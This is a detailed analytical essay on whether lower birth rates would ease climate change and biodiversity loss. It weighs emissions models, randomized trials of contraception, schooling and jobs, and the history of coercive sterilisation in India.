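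Preventing unplanned births is the most useful scenario in the table for policy, because it requires no coercion. It leads to 900 million fewer people in 2050 and 3 billion fewer in 2100 than slowly falling fertility does. Bradshaw and Brook modeled it by removing 16% of births, which they calculated by dividing 33 million unplanned births by 208 million pregnancies. Dividing by births would have given nearly a quarter, so 16% understates the share of births that are unplanned. But removing all unplanned births overstates the effect, because many are only mistimed and the parents would have had a child later.

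Since 2014 the world has left the fastest path, in which the population never exceeds 7.95 billion. The actual population passed that number in 2022. Bradshaw and Brook concluded that fertility decline would mainly help people's distant descendants, and that technology and lower consumption would bring results sooner.

In a reply that reused the title *Human population reduction is not a quick fix for environmental problems*, Cafaro argued that nothing else is a quick fix either and that the long delay is a reason to start sooner. Ehrlich and Holdren had made the same argument in 1971. It is a good argument if each person will still be doing a lot of damage when the population eventually shrinks, but that is doubtful for carbon dioxide.

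### Why late savings are small savings

Mark Budolfson, Kevin Kuruc and three colleagues turned this doubt into a formula in *Is Less Really More*, which they revised in December 2025. Suppose the population $N$ changes at a yearly rate $g$ (negative if it shrinks) and emissions per person $\epsilon$ fall at a rate $d$:

$$N(t) = N_0 e^{gt}, \qquad \epsilon(t) = \epsilon_0 e^{-dt}$$

Multiplying the two gives total yearly emissions, which start at $E_0$ and fall at the rate $d-g$:

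$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-(d-g)t}$$

Since warming depends on total emissions over time, the next step is to add them up. Summing all future years and including past emissions $E_h$ gives

$$\bar{E} = E_h + \int_0^\infty E_0 e^{-(d-g)t}\,dt = E_h + \frac{E_0}{d-g}$$

The integral is finite only if $d$ is larger than $g$. Otherwise emissions never fall and the total grows without limit.

In one example, the population shrinks by 0.2% a year and emissions per person fall by 1.8% a year, so total emissions fall by 2% a year. Future emissions then add up to $1/0.02 = 50$ years of emissions at today's rate. Past emissions come to roughly the same amount, so the all-time total is about 100 years' worth.

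If births rise just enough to keep the population level, $g$ is zero and future emissions become $1/0.018 \approx 56$ years' worth. That adds about a tenth to future emissions and a little over 5% to the all-time total. Keeping the population level would take 12% more births worldwide, whereas Budolfson and colleagues cite evidence that a one-off payment worth a tenth of a family's yearly income raises births by at most about 4%.

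By the same formula, if lower birth rates made the population shrink by 0.4% a year instead of 0.2%, future emissions would be 45 years' worth instead of 50, and the all-time total would fall by about 5%.

Lower birth rates have a small effect on emissions because they change population size slowly, and emissions per person fall in the meantime. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in annual population growth takes about 50 years to make a population 10% larger or smaller. By then, emissions per person, falling at 1.8% a year, are nearly 60% lower.

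### What if emissions per person fall slowly?

The result depends heavily on $d$. If a change in births adds $\Delta$ to the growth rate, future emissions rise by the fraction

$$\frac{\Delta}{d-g-\Delta}$$

so the slower emissions are falling, the more a given change in births matters. The table repeats the example, raising $g$ from −0.2% to zero, at different speeds. The second and third columns count future emissions in years' worth of today's.

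| Yearly fall in total emissions before the change | Shrinking population | Level population | Rise in future emissions | Rise in all-time total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (roughly the pace needed for 2°C) | 25 | 26 | 5% | 2% |
| 2% (the published example) | 50 | 56 | 11% | 6% |
| 0.8% | 125 | 167 | 33% | 24% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 333 | 67% | 53% |

If total emissions fall by 0.5% a year, the same modest change in births adds two thirds to future emissions. Budolfson and colleagues mention a slow decline only in a footnote, where total emissions fall by 1% a year. They estimate that the change in births would then raise all-time emissions by 10%, but their own formula gives about 17%.

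The slow rows are plausible. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year from 2016 to 2025 while the population grew by a little under 1%, so emissions per person fell by only about 0.6% a year. If that continued while the population shrank by 0.2% a year, total emissions would fall by 0.8% a year, as in the third row. The published example assumes that emissions per person will fall by 1.8% a year, about three times the recent rate. That is also plausible, since clean energy is growing fast and American emissions per person have fallen by about 2% a year since 2000, but it hasn't happened yet worldwide.

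The slow rows also lead to severe warming whatever the birth rate. By a rough extrapolation from CSIRO's carbon budgets, 65 years of emissions at today's rate would bring an even chance of passing 3°C. In the third row, emissions reach about twice that amount even if the population shrinks. Lower birth rates would make a large difference to warming only where technology had already failed, and even there they would not prevent an extreme outcome, only make it less severe.

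The formula also covers an infinite future, and most of what it adds in the slow rows comes after 2100, so the next few decades need a separate estimate. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right, the world will have about 10% fewer people in 2056 than the United Nations expects. Assuming that the gap widens steadily, that the missing people would have emitted as much as everyone else, and that emissions per person stay constant, the world would emit about 65 billion tonnes less carbon dioxide over those thirty years, or a year and a half of present emissions. This would avoid about 0.04°C of warming. The actual reduction would be smaller, since most of the missing people would be children in poorer countries.

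### The full climate-economy model

Budolfson and colleagues also tested the idea in a detailed model based on DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus built to weigh the costs of climate change. In DICE, workers and machines produce output, output causes emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming destroys part of the output. Budolfson's team added three features: workers produce ideas, children and retired people consume without producing, and emissions from clearing land rise in proportion to population.

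One study compared two futures. In the first, the population follows the United Nations' projection to 2100 and then shrinks, with fertility settling at 1.66 births per woman. In the second, fertility rises immediately to replacement in every country below it, and the population levels off at about 13.5 billion. The gap between the two populations doesn't reach 10% until 2080. By 2200 it is 90%, or just over 6 billion people.

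Under current climate policies, warming by 2200 reaches 4.17°C with the shrinking population and 4.25°C with the larger one. If the world cuts emissions fast enough to end the century only just above 2°C, warming is the same to three decimal places for both populations. If it makes little effort, warming reaches 5.89°C with the shrinking population and 6.36°C with the larger one, a difference of 0.47°C. Budolfson's team also ran 192 combinations of assumptions about policy, climate, damage and innovation. In nearly all of those that avoid the worst emissions path, the difference stayed below 0.1°C.

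They did this without assuming that a larger population would invent clean technology faster, an assumption that would have strengthened their case. They also criticised earlier studies for comparing populations that could not diverge so quickly. One study compared populations of 8 billion and 12 billion in 2060, but the United Nations' 95% range for that year was 9.7 to 10.7 billion.

Their result also explains why Casey and Galor's 35% cut in emissions can be right and still reduce warming only a little. The 35% applies to emissions in a single year, 2100. If emissions by then are a third of today's, a 35% cut saves about a tenth of what people emit now, and only from that date on.

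The extra births in the experiment are mostly in countries with low fertility and high emissions. A version with 11 regions accounts for this and raises warming in the larger-population future to 4.29°C, a difference of 0.12°C between the two futures. But sub-Saharan Africa has almost the same population in both futures until 2100, because its fertility is mostly above replacement already. The model therefore tests the effect of births recovering in places like China and Europe, while most population programmes aim to lower births in Africa. Africans emit much less per person, so a similar change there would probably affect the climate even less.

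A larger population could eventually lead to a cooler world than a smaller one. If, from 2150, people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit, as assumed in DICE, the larger population removes more each year because its economy is larger. About 60 years later the two worlds are equally warm, and after that the larger population's is cooler. This depends on governments paying for the removal, and a climate benefit that begins after 2200 is no reason to prefer more births now.

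Many governments plan to meet a fixed temperature target. If they do, a smaller population lowers the cost of meeting it instead of reducing warming, because each person can emit a little more within the same carbon budget. Scovronick and colleagues (2017) calculated the savings with an earlier version of DICE. They stressed that the best emissions path depends on whether society wants the largest number of happy people or the highest average happiness.

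### Do smaller families consume more?

In the first decades after births fall, income per person usually rises. If a country of 100 people, 60 of whom work, had five fewer children, the same 60 workers would support 95 people and income per person would rise by about 5%. Total output would stay the same, so emissions wouldn't fall at first.

Output may even rise when birth rates fall, because parents with fewer children have more time for paid work and can spend more on each child's schooling, and each worker later has more land and machinery. These effects produce the 15% gain in Casey and Galor's model of Nigeria. In some versions of their calculation, emissions were briefly higher in the low-fertility case because a larger share of the population was of working age.

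In Budolfson and colleagues' model, higher fertility makes people poorer on average for decades, because children cost money long before they earn any. The extra ideas and younger workforce raise incomes only once the larger generations are working. Productivity is about 3% higher by 2100 and more than 10% higher by 2200.

The extra income offsets only part of the environmental benefit of fewer births. The cut in Nigerian births leaves somewhat over a quarter fewer people in 2100. Using Casey and Galor's exponent, 15% more income raises carbon dioxide emissions by about 3%. The increase is 6% using the exponent Dasgupta and colleagues found for ecological footprints, and 9% using the one Wiedmann's team found for materials. Even if pressure per person rose in proportion to income, total pressure would still be about a sixth lower. The objection that smaller families simply consume the difference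 is therefore mostly wrong in the long run, though it holds for the first fifteen or twenty years.

### Why land follows population more closely

Population matters more for farmland use than for carbon dioxide emissions, for three reasons. Cropland per person has been falling by only a little over 1% a year. It cannot approach zero the way carbon emissions can, because everyone has to eat. And children need food from birth, while in most economic models they cause no industrial emissions until they grow up and work.

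The third difference is that land use depends on how many people are alive now, whereas the carbon dioxide in the air has built up since coal mining began. A country with 10% fewer people needs roughly 10% less cropland that same year, but cutting emissions by 10% for one year hardly changes the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. That is why Engström and Kolk found that a smaller population would save far more of today's cropland than of today's emissions.

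The population peak matters most, because species that die out when farmland is at its largest don't come back when it shrinks. A peak of 9 billion people instead of 10.3 billion would be 13% lower and, at the same yields and diets, would spare about 200 million hectares of cropland, roughly the area of Mexico. In practice it would spare less, because the higher peak would come later, giving yields more time to improve.

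The environmental benefit of lower birth rates also depends on where they occur. Bradshaw and Brook compared their regional population projections with a map of 35 biodiversity hotspots, the areas with the most species found nowhere else and the greatest threats to them. They projected the heaviest pressure in Africa and South Asia. Their projections held birth rates at 2013 levels, which exaggerates population growth, and India's fertility has since dropped below replacement. The finding for Africa looks more secure. An additional person there adds little to global warming, but feeding them may well require clearing forest for farmland.

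Budolfson and colleagues found that population hardly matters for warming. That finding does not apply to wildlife, because their main analysis left out biodiversity, other animals and pollution other than greenhouse gases.

### The dispute over species loss

Conservation scientists disagree about whether protecting biodiversity requires smaller human populations. In a 2022 journal article, Cafaro, Hansson and Götmark argued that overpopulation is a major cause of biodiversity loss and that smaller populations are needed to save the remaining wildlife. Alice Hughes and colleagues responded in the same journal in 2023 that smaller populations are neither necessary nor sufficient for conservation. Cafaro's side published a rebuttal, The Overpopulation Project's *Smaller human populations are neither a necessary nor sufficient condition for biodiversity*, which quotes Hughes and colleagues at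 length.

Cafaro's group and Hughes's group agree that smaller populations would not be enough unless people also consumed less, but they disagree about whether smaller populations are necessary. Even if overpopulation is a major cause of species loss, reducing the other causes might be enough. Hughes's group expects that it would be, while Cafaro's group thinks that is unlikely.

Hughes and colleagues rely mainly on evidence about who creates the demand behind environmental damage. The fishing fleets that are expanding belong mostly to large companies in rich countries. Rising demand for biofuels drives clearing in the tropics, and eating less meat would free a great deal of habitat. On this view, farmers in poor countries clear forest largely for distant customers, and better farming methods could protect wildlife and feed people "regardless of population size". They also warn that attempts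 to control population have violated human rights.

Cafaro's side relies on studies of population density and has compiled a bibliography of more than 160 works on population and conservation. It replies that demand for meat, fish and biofuels is the number of consumers times what each consumes, so Hughes and colleagues cannot blame one factor and exempt the other. It also rejects the suggestion that only coercion lowers births, citing decades of voluntary family planning.

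Hughes and colleagues wrote that there was "no scientific evidence" that high population is a direct driver of biodiversity loss. This depends partly on the definition of "direct driver", which ecologists usually reserve for things that themselves kill or displace wildlife, such as clearing land, hunting, pollution and invasive species. Population and income are indirect drivers because they act through these. Hughes and colleagues are right by that definition, but it also means that eating meat is not a direct driver.

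The statistics support Cafaro's side, but not conclusively. According to Bradshaw and Brook, countries with denser populations have more threatened species. But worldwide, density correlates only weakly with recorded extinctions, partly because extinctions are poorly recorded. People and wild species also both tend to concentrate in warm, wet and fertile places, so a crowded country may have more threatened species partly because it had more species to begin with.

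Cafaro and Götmark had the same problem in their study of European immigration in The Journal of Population and Sustainability's *Special Issue* (2019). They could calculate the effect of each of five population scenarios on greenhouse gas emissions, but not on wildlife. They still concluded that "greater human numbers reduce biodiversity". That is probably right as a general tendency, but it can't be used to estimate how many species a given fall in births would save.

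In the same issue, Fred Naggs, a zoologist who studies land snails, compared two tropical islands that have lost much of their forest. He blamed population growth on the island itself for the loss on Madagascar, and outside demand for natural resources for the loss on Sumatra. Lower birth rates on Madagascar could therefore reduce the pressure on its remaining forest within a few decades, as fewer young adults go looking for land. On Sumatra, they would do little to reduce foreign demand for what its cleared land produces.

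## Do schooling, contraception, child survival and paid work lower birth rates?

Lower birth rates could relieve some of the pressure on Madagascar's forests, if they can be achieved without coercion. Supporters of lower birth rates usually propose contraception, girls' schooling, better child health and paid jobs for women. Countries with more of all four have lower birth rates, but they are also richer and more urban, so comparing countries cannot show which measures are responsible. Better evidence comes from programmes that reached some people but not their neighbours, often because researchers chose the recipients at random.

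### Home visits in Matlab

The most famous family planning programme of this kind began in 1977 in Matlab, a rural part of Bangladesh. PRB's *Family Planning and Family Well-Being* describes Matlab as a religiously conservative area of 149 villages and 180,000 people. Health workers repeatedly visited married women at home and offered them a choice of contraceptives. Over time they also brought vaccines and other care for mothers and children. Comparison villages had only the government's ordinary services.

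*Family Planning as an Investment in Development* (2007), by the economists Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz, covers 141 villages in Bangladesh from 1974 to 1996, about half of which received family planning home visits. By 1982 fertility was about 15% lower in the villages with visits, and the gap remained in 1996. Bangladeshi women had six or seven children on average in the 1970s, so a 15% reduction is about one fewer child per woman.

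The Matlab villages were not assigned to the programme at random, which is the main weakness of the evidence. Joshi and Schultz partly addressed this by using a census from before the programme began. Some of the benefits also spread into neighbouring comparison villages, which would make the measured gap too small. Through the visits, women who could not easily leave home got contraceptives in private from someone who could also advise them on side effects. Matlab is good evidence that an intensive voluntary programme can lower births for two decades, but it can't show which part of the programme mattered because the visits provided supplies, privacy and advice together.

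The programme's cost per birth prevented depends on the period and the accounting method. Vincent Fauveau, who edited a book on the Matlab work, estimated it at $60 in the late 1980s, well below earlier estimates. An estimate for the government's ordinary programme in the comparison villages was $298, but that figure is shaky because there was no obvious group without a programme to compare them with.

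### Free contraception in Burkina Faso

If poor women go without contraception because they can't afford it, making it free should lower births. Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues tested this on 14,545 households in rural Burkina Faso (*The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*, 2025). The country has one of the highest fertility rates in the world, and its government was considering free contraception at the time. The researchers wanted to predict the policy's effect, according to a summary by J-PAL, a network of economists who run such trials (*The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso*).

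The researchers randomly split 100 public health centres into two groups of 50. Near the first 50, married women aged 17 to 35 got vouchers that paid for all family planning services for three years, including removing an implant or treating side effects. Near the other 50, the vouchers gave a 10% discount, which the researchers treated as close to no change. Money looked like a real obstacle, since 41% of the women said they could not afford contraception if they wanted it. An implant cost about $5 to insert and $4 to remove, in places where half the population lives on $250 a year or less.

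Over the three years, 62% of the women with the discount had a baby. The share was 1.7 percentage points lower among women with free contraception, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −4.1 to +0.7 points). Given the trial's precision, Dupas and colleagues calculated that thirty years of free contraception would lower a woman's lifetime births, which number roughly six, by at most about a third of a child.

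The free vouchers did not lead more women to use contraception. Women who had them were slightly more likely to use a voucher (17% against 14%), but about 53% of each group used medical contraception at some point during the three years. The vouchers mostly paid for contraception that women would have bought anyway.

The researchers also tested whether women wanted many children because of mistaken beliefs. In some villages they held public debates on family size, or showed a film with the same arguments, and then took an anonymous vote to show people what their neighbours really thought. A typical meeting started with about 95 people. In other villages they told families how far child deaths had fallen. Neither measure changed people's beliefs, contraceptive use or births, and neither made free contraception work better.

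Free contraception may have had some effect among women with more reason to respond to the offer. Where neither spouse wanted a child within two years, it raised contraceptive use by 3.9 percentage points and lowered pregnancies by 3.7, but births fell by only 1.3 points, which is well within chance (Dupas and colleagues, appendix). Surveys count current pregnancies before the births occur, so a longer follow-up might find somewhat fewer births in this group. But the researchers looked at many groups, and a few such results will appear by chance.

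Terrorism spread during the trial, the pandemic delayed the final survey, and researchers had to interview people in a third of the villages by phone. The government also began offering free contraception nationally in the second half of 2020, too late to affect many of the births in the trial. These problems mostly affected both groups alike, so they are unlikely to have hidden a large effect. The finding should hold for much of the rural Sahel, where women want about as many children as those in the trial, but it is a poor guide to countries where women want two or three children and have four.

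### A radio campaign in the same country

A few years earlier, a different approach had done better in Burkina Faso. Researchers randomly chose 8 of 16 local radio stations to carry broadcasts by Development Media International, a health-campaign charity. For two and a half years, these stations aired ten short spots a day and three hour-long phone-in programmes a week, many of them about side effects.

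*Mass Media and Contraception Use* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2026) found that use of modern contraception was 5.1 percentage points higher where the campaign ran than the 29.5% elsewhere. An earlier version, *The Media or the Message* (2021), put the gain at 5.9 points. Clinics in the campaign areas also held more family planning consultations and handed out more pills, so the evidence for an increase does not come only from what women told interviewers.

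The campaign worked by correcting the fear that modern contraception causes sterility. The share of women who believed this fell from 26% to 17%, while the number of children women wanted did not change. Women who had used contraception before the campaign, often on and off, responded most.

The researchers also gave radios to some women who had none. This raised contraceptive use where the campaign ran but lowered it by 4.6 points where it did not. Men presented 83% of the peak listening time on the ordinary stations, callers often condemned family planning, and most women in these communities did not use contraception. Glennerster and colleagues suspect that the broadcasts increased the pressure to conform, which fits the Dasguptas' argument about imitation. Broadcasts may encourage smaller families, as cable television perhaps did in India, but they can also keep fertility high when they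 carry the views of a high-fertility community.

Births probably fell, though the evidence is weak. In campaign areas, 15.9% of women had given birth in the previous year, compared with 17.4% elsewhere, which is 9% lower. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if the campaign did nothing, was 0.069. In the 2021 version of the analysis, the gap was slightly smaller and the p-value was 0.38. With only 16 stations, modest changes in method can change such a result a lot.

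Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the campaign cost $770 per birth averted in the pilot and $139 when it went national in 2019, because the same programmes then reached six times as many women. These estimates seem cautious. The researchers assume that the pilot prevented 1,600 births a year among 625,000 women, but a fall of 1.5 births per 100 women would be about 9,400 births, which would lower the pilot's cost to roughly $130 each. Either way, the effect on total births is small. The national campaign's 10,000 births averted a year are between 1% and 2% of all births in Burkina Faso.

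### Why more contraception need not mean fewer births

The two trials in Burkina Faso are consistent with each other, since births fell only where contraceptive use rose. In Lusaka, the capital of Zambia, use rose as women given a clinic voucher took up new methods, but they had no fewer births than women without one. *Contraceptive Access and Fertility* (Ashraf, Field and Leight, 2014) covers 1,799 married women in that trial. The researchers gave 1,031 of them, chosen at random, a voucher for a free appointment within an hour at a clinic that was usually out of stock of injectables and almost never had implants.

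The explanation is that women who used a new method because of the voucher were more likely than other new users to have been relying on traditional methods, such as withdrawal. By American estimates, about 85 in 100 couples who use nothing will conceive within a year, compared with about 20 in 100 who use withdrawal and about 4 in 100 who use injectables. Moving 100 women from nothing to injectables therefore prevents about 81 pregnancies a year, while moving 100 from withdrawal to injectables prevents only about 16, although both changes count as 100 new users in the statistics.

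Contraceptive use can also fail to lower birth rates for other reasons. Many women use contraception to space births, and a woman who wants five children may still have five if she waits three years between them instead of two. Many others stop using it. In the radio study, nearly half of the women who were using a modern method at the start had stopped by the end. Couples who feel protected may also abstain less. In the campaign areas, 58% of women had recently had sex, compared with 50% elsewhere, though that difference could be due to chance.

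A husband's involvement can also affect how many children a woman has. In the Zambian trial, researchers gave half of the vouchers to wives alone and half to couples together. Wives who got the voucher in private had fewer births over the following year than wives whose husbands knew about it, but neither group differed clearly from the women who got no voucher.

A pattern shows up when the programmes stand side by side:

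| Programme | What it offered | Effect on births |
|---|---|---|
| Matlab, Bangladesh | Home visits, choice of methods, later child health care | About 15% lower |
| Navrongo, Ghana | Community services with education and counselling | 15% lower |
| Malawi | Services and counselling for women who had recently given birth | From 9% to 5% of women over two years |
| Burkina Faso, radio | Information and persuasion | About 9% lower, uncertain |
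| Zambia | Quick, free appointments | None |
| Ethiopia | Contraceptives on credit | None |
| Burkina Faso, vouchers | Free contraception | None clear |

Programmes that talked to women as well as supplying them with contraception lowered births, while those that only made contraception cheaper or easier to get did not. The comparison is rough, since the Malawian result may reflect longer gaps between births and critics have found flaws in the design of both Matlab and Navrongo. Still, it suggests that governments that want fewer births should spend less on price cuts and more on advice, follow-up and addressing fear of side effects.

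### Schooling

Staying in school can lower births in several ways. A girl in school usually puts off marriage, and in many places a pregnancy would end her schooling. Later she may earn more, so time away from work would cost her more, and she may have more say in decisions at home. She may also learn how contraception works.

In western Kenya, Esther Duflo, Pascaline Dupas and Michael Kremer ran a trial in 328 primary schools with about 19,000 pupils who were in sixth grade in 2003. Primary education was officially free, but families had to buy uniforms. In some of the schools, a charity gave the pupils two free uniforms over the last three years of primary school. After three years, 16% of girls had dropped out, compared with 19% without the free uniforms, and 13% had been pregnant, compared with 16%. The researchers followed the pupils for seven years, until they were about 20, and concluded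 that the uniforms had reduced teenage marriage and pregnancy.

Some schools also got training for teachers in the government's HIV curriculum, which told pupils to abstain until marriage. The training alone reduced neither pregnancy nor sexually transmitted infection. Combined with the uniforms, it reduced infection but prevented fewer pregnancies than the uniforms alone. Duflo, Dupas and Kremer argue that the abstinence message pushed some girls away from casual relationships and towards early marriage, where pregnancy is likely.

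The same three economists ran a longer trial in Ghana. In 2008 they held a lottery that gave full scholarships to 682 of 2,064 young people who had passed the exam for senior high school but had not enrolled, mostly because their families could not pay. The scholarships raised the share who finished secondary school by about 26 percentage points. By about age 25, women who had won scholarships had on average about 0.2 fewer children than the other women. They also did better at work, mainly because more of them got public-sector jobs, but men who had won scholarships did not.

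That effect is large for a programme that did not address family size. But 25 is too young to tell whether these women will have smaller families or only later ones, since Ghanaian women go on having children into their forties. A study of Nigeria's free primary schooling in the 1970s, by Una Okonkwo Osili and Bridget Terry Long, found that each extra year of school lowered births by 0.26 per woman, but it also counted births only up to age 25. The Ghanaian results come from girls who passed an exam but were kept out by fees, so they probably don't carry over to girls who leave primary school unable to read.

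Delay has some effect on population even when family size stays the same, because it stretches out the generations. In a population with steady birth and death rates, the yearly growth rate is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{\ln R}{T}$$

where $R$ is the number of daughters per woman who survive to have children themselves and $T$ is the average age at which women give birth. With 1.8 surviving daughters and an average age of 27, the population grows by 2.2% a year. If every birth comes two years later and nothing else changes, growth slows to 2.0%, and after fifty years there are about 7% fewer people. In a country where fertility is already at replacement, $R$ is 1, its logarithm is zero, and later births no longer change long-run growth. Delay is therefore most useful in the countries where fertility is still high.

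### Child survival

Many demographers think that parents have large families partly because they expect some of their children to die. If so, vaccines and clean water should lower births, but population growth will slow only if births fall by more than the number of lives saved.

If women have six children each and 10% of them die young, 5.4 survive. Halving those deaths raises the number of survivors to 5.7 at the same birth rate. For that number to return to 5.4, births would have to fall by about 0.3 per woman, to about 5.7. If they fall by only half that much, the population grows slightly faster than before.

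When fewer children die, births could in principle fall by more than deaths do. Suppose a couple want to be 99% sure that at least one child will survive. If a fifth of children die, they need three births, since the chance of losing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. On average, 2.4 of the children survive. If only a tenth die, two births are enough, and on average 1.8 survive. Demographers call the extra births "hoarding", and where it is strong, saving children's lives slows population growth.

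The evidence suggests that saving children's lives usually doesn't reduce births enough to slow population growth. David Roodman, who reviewed the research in 2014 for the charity evaluator GiveWell, concluded that saving a child's life rarely prevents more than one birth. He thought births fell by nearly one for each life saved where families were already small and planned, but by less where women had many children and used little contraception. Adrienne Lucas found that births rose when Sri Lanka eradicated malaria after the Second World War, probably because healthier women carried more pregnancies to term. Child health programmes in the poorest countries therefore probably make the population grow a little faster at first. They are still worthwhile because they save children's lives, but this weakens the case for them as a way to limit population growth.

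Parents may also be slow to notice that fewer children are dying. In Burkina Faso, deaths before the age of five fell from 179 per 1,000 births in 2000 to 91 in 2018. Women in the free contraception trial thought, on average, that about 20% of children died, when the true figure in their area was close to 10%. The researchers showed some families a chart of the improvement. Over 95% said they understood it and about half said it was new to them, but three years later their estimates were no different from those of other families. Nearly 30% of the women had lost a child themselves, and that experience may outweigh a chart. Because the chart did not change beliefs, the trial could not test whether correct beliefs would lower births.

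The programme in Matlab reduced both births and child deaths, and women still had fewer surviving children. Child health care and contraception together can slow population growth even where better child survival alone would not.

### Paid work

A young woman with a job would lose income by having a baby, and the job gives her parents a reason to delay her wedding. But women with fewer children also find it easier to take jobs, so researchers who simply compare women with and without jobs could mistake effect for cause.

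The economist Robert Jensen ran an experiment that changed young women's job prospects and nothing else. Call centres and other back-office firms were growing quickly around Delhi, but people in the villages beyond the city knew little about them. For three years, Jensen paid recruiters to visit 80 villages, chosen at random from 160, to tell young women about the jobs and help them apply. At the end, women in these villages who had been 15 to 21 at the start were five to six percentage points less likely to have married or had a child than those in the other 80 villages. More of them were working or had gone on to further training. On average, they also wanted about a third of a child fewer and expected to work for more of their lives.

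Only a small minority of the women got these jobs, so much of the effect must have come from knowing that such work existed. This is more encouraging for governments than if a programme had to hire every woman it influenced. But recruiters can only advertise jobs that exist. The firms wanted women with secondary schooling and some English, and the villages Jensen studied were within reach of a city of well over ten million people.

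Factories can employ women with less education. Rachel Heath and Mushfiq Mobarak studied the garment industry in Bangladesh, which employs millions of women. They compared villages near the factories with villages farther away, before and after the factories opened, and compared girls with their own brothers. Girls who grew up near factories married and had children later. Living near a factory for about six years, the average in their sample, reduced the chance of an early marriage or birth by more than a quarter. Younger girls also stayed in school longer, apparently because the factories paid more to workers who could read and count.

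Factory owners did not choose their sites at random and may have preferred places that were already changing. Comparing women with their brothers only partly solves this problem, because a modernizing district may change girls' lives more than boys'. Like the schooling trials, both studies followed women only through their teens and twenties. Much of the region where birth rates are highest has few employers of either kind. In rural Burkina Faso, 81% of adults are subsistence farmers, and another child gives a family that farms by hand another worker.

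### Wanted children or lack of access?

These trials are part of a long argument about why fertility is high. In 1994 the economist Lant Pritchett found that the number of children women said they wanted explained 90% of the differences between countries in how many they had. He concluded that access to contraception mattered little, and that fertility falls when women want fewer children because they are better educated and more of their babies survive. The demographer John Bongaarts held that family planning programmes had an important effect of their own.

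Each side has a measure that makes its case look stronger than it is. Wanted family size follows actual family size partly because parents come to accept the number of children they have. Parents of six rarely tell an interviewer that they wanted four. Bongaarts's side relies on "unmet need", the share of women who don't want a child soon (usually within two years) and use no contraception. About a quarter of women in sub-Saharan Africa are in this position. Many of them have reasons other than a lack of supplies, though the term suggests otherwise. They most often cite fear of side effects, and some have husbands who object.

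In the Burkina Faso voucher trial, 38% of the women had an unmet need for contraception at the start, by the standard definition, but free contraception did not clearly lower births even among them. The women's stated wishes about family size predicted their behaviour much better than unmet need did. They wanted six children on average, their husbands wanted nine, and 92% of the women wanted at least one more child.

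In 2010, women in rural Burkina Faso had an average of 6.7 children and wanted 5.9, according to survey figures used by Glennerster and colleagues. Preventing every unwanted birth would have lowered fertility by 12%, leaving it far above replacement. Access to contraception could lower fertility more where the gap between the number of children women have and the number they want is wider. In Lusaka in the early 2000s, about half of pregnant women said they had not wanted to become pregnant when they did, though many of them may have wanted a child later.

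Pritchett's side has the stronger argument for the countries where fertility is highest, but we still need to explain why women there want many children. In the Burkina Faso trial, 81% of women and 74% of men said they could not cope in old age without their children's support. Men expected only about a fifth of their children to send home enough money to keep their parents, so one reason to have another child is to improve the chance that at least one will. Dupas and colleagues concluded that reducing poverty and extending social protection would lower fertility more than family planning would. There is some direct evidence for this from Namibia, where the government extended old-age pensions in the 1990s to groups that had received little or nothing under apartheid. Pauline Rossi, one of Dupas's co-authors, and Mathilde Godard found that fertility fell substantially, most of all among older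 mothers.

It also adds to the doubts about persuading couples who want large families to have fewer children, because a woman who still depends on her children in old age could end up worse off.

### Why whole countries changed more than the trials did

Women in Bangladesh now have about two children each, down from nearly seven in the mid-1970s. In Kenya, the number has fallen from about eight in the late 1970s to a little over three. No trial has produced a fall nearly that large. *Family Planning Program Effects* (2016), a review by Grant Miller and Kimberly Babiarz, found that family planning programmes explained only 4% to 20% of the fall in fertility, even counting only the studies that found an effect. The Matlab programme's effect is near the top of that range, since one child fewer per woman is about a fifth of Bangladesh's decline.

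Part of the reason is that a trial measures only the difference between two groups in the same changing society, so it misses anything that affects both equally. In the Burkina Faso radio study, contraceptive use rose from 23% to 29.5% in two and a half years where no campaign ran, a larger rise than the campaign itself produced. The trial's estimate leaves out the effect of whatever caused that rise, perhaps new clinics, schools, phones or relatives in town.

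Trials also tend to change one thing for a few people for a few years. If couples copy their neighbours, as in the model by Barrett, Dasgupta and colleagues, then scholarships for three girls in a village may not change what people there consider a normal family, while schooling a whole generation could. The measures may also depend on one another. Schooling or a job can make a woman want two children, and she then needs contraception to stop at two. The Burkina Faso trial was meant to test this by combining free contraception with debates and information, but a single evening's debate is a poor substitute for ten years of school.

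So the trials could be underestimating what the same measures would do if combined across a country for a generation. They could also be about right, if most of the national declines came from rising incomes, city life and changing ideas that governments didn't plan. Trials cannot settle which is true, because nobody can randomly assign whole countries to forty years of development.

Sub-Saharan Africa has a little over 40 million births a year. If programmes as effective as Matlab's reached the entire region at once and cut births by 15%, the region would have roughly 190 million fewer people after thirty years. That is nearly a tenth of the population the United Nations expects there, enough to matter for farmland and forests. At the region's present emissions of 1.6 tonnes per person, the smaller population would lower the world's greenhouse gas emissions by about 0.6%.

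## Political obstacles to programmes that lower birth rates

Extending a programme like Matlab's across sub-Saharan Africa would require governments that want lower birth rates, donors or taxpayers who keep paying for years, and women who trust the health workers who visit their homes. Coercive programmes in India and China have made all three harder to find.

### India's Emergency

In 1951 India started the world's first state programme to limit population growth. From the mid-1960s the central government set targets for sterilisations and intrauterine devices (IUDs) in each state, and paid people who accepted either. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, toured the districts and pressed officials to sterilise more people. Doctors performed 8.3 million sterilisations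 in 1976–77 (Singh and Vincent, 2026, *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence*). About 6.2 million of these were vasectomies, four times as many as the year before.

Officials reached such numbers by threatening people's livelihoods. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) describes how teachers, and in some states police officers and tax collectors, had to bring in a set number of people for sterilisation, often every week, or risk losing their pay or their jobs. Families needed a sterilisation certificate to get public housing, irrigation water or a ration card. Many of the people sterilised were ineligible under the programme's own rules, which excluded the unmarried, people over 55 and anyone with fewer than two children. In April 1976 police opened fire at Turkman Gate, a Muslim quarter of Delhi, on residents who resisted demolitions and sterilisation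 (The Week's *50 years after Emergency India confronts its sterilisation past*, 2025). Gandhi lost the March 1977 election.

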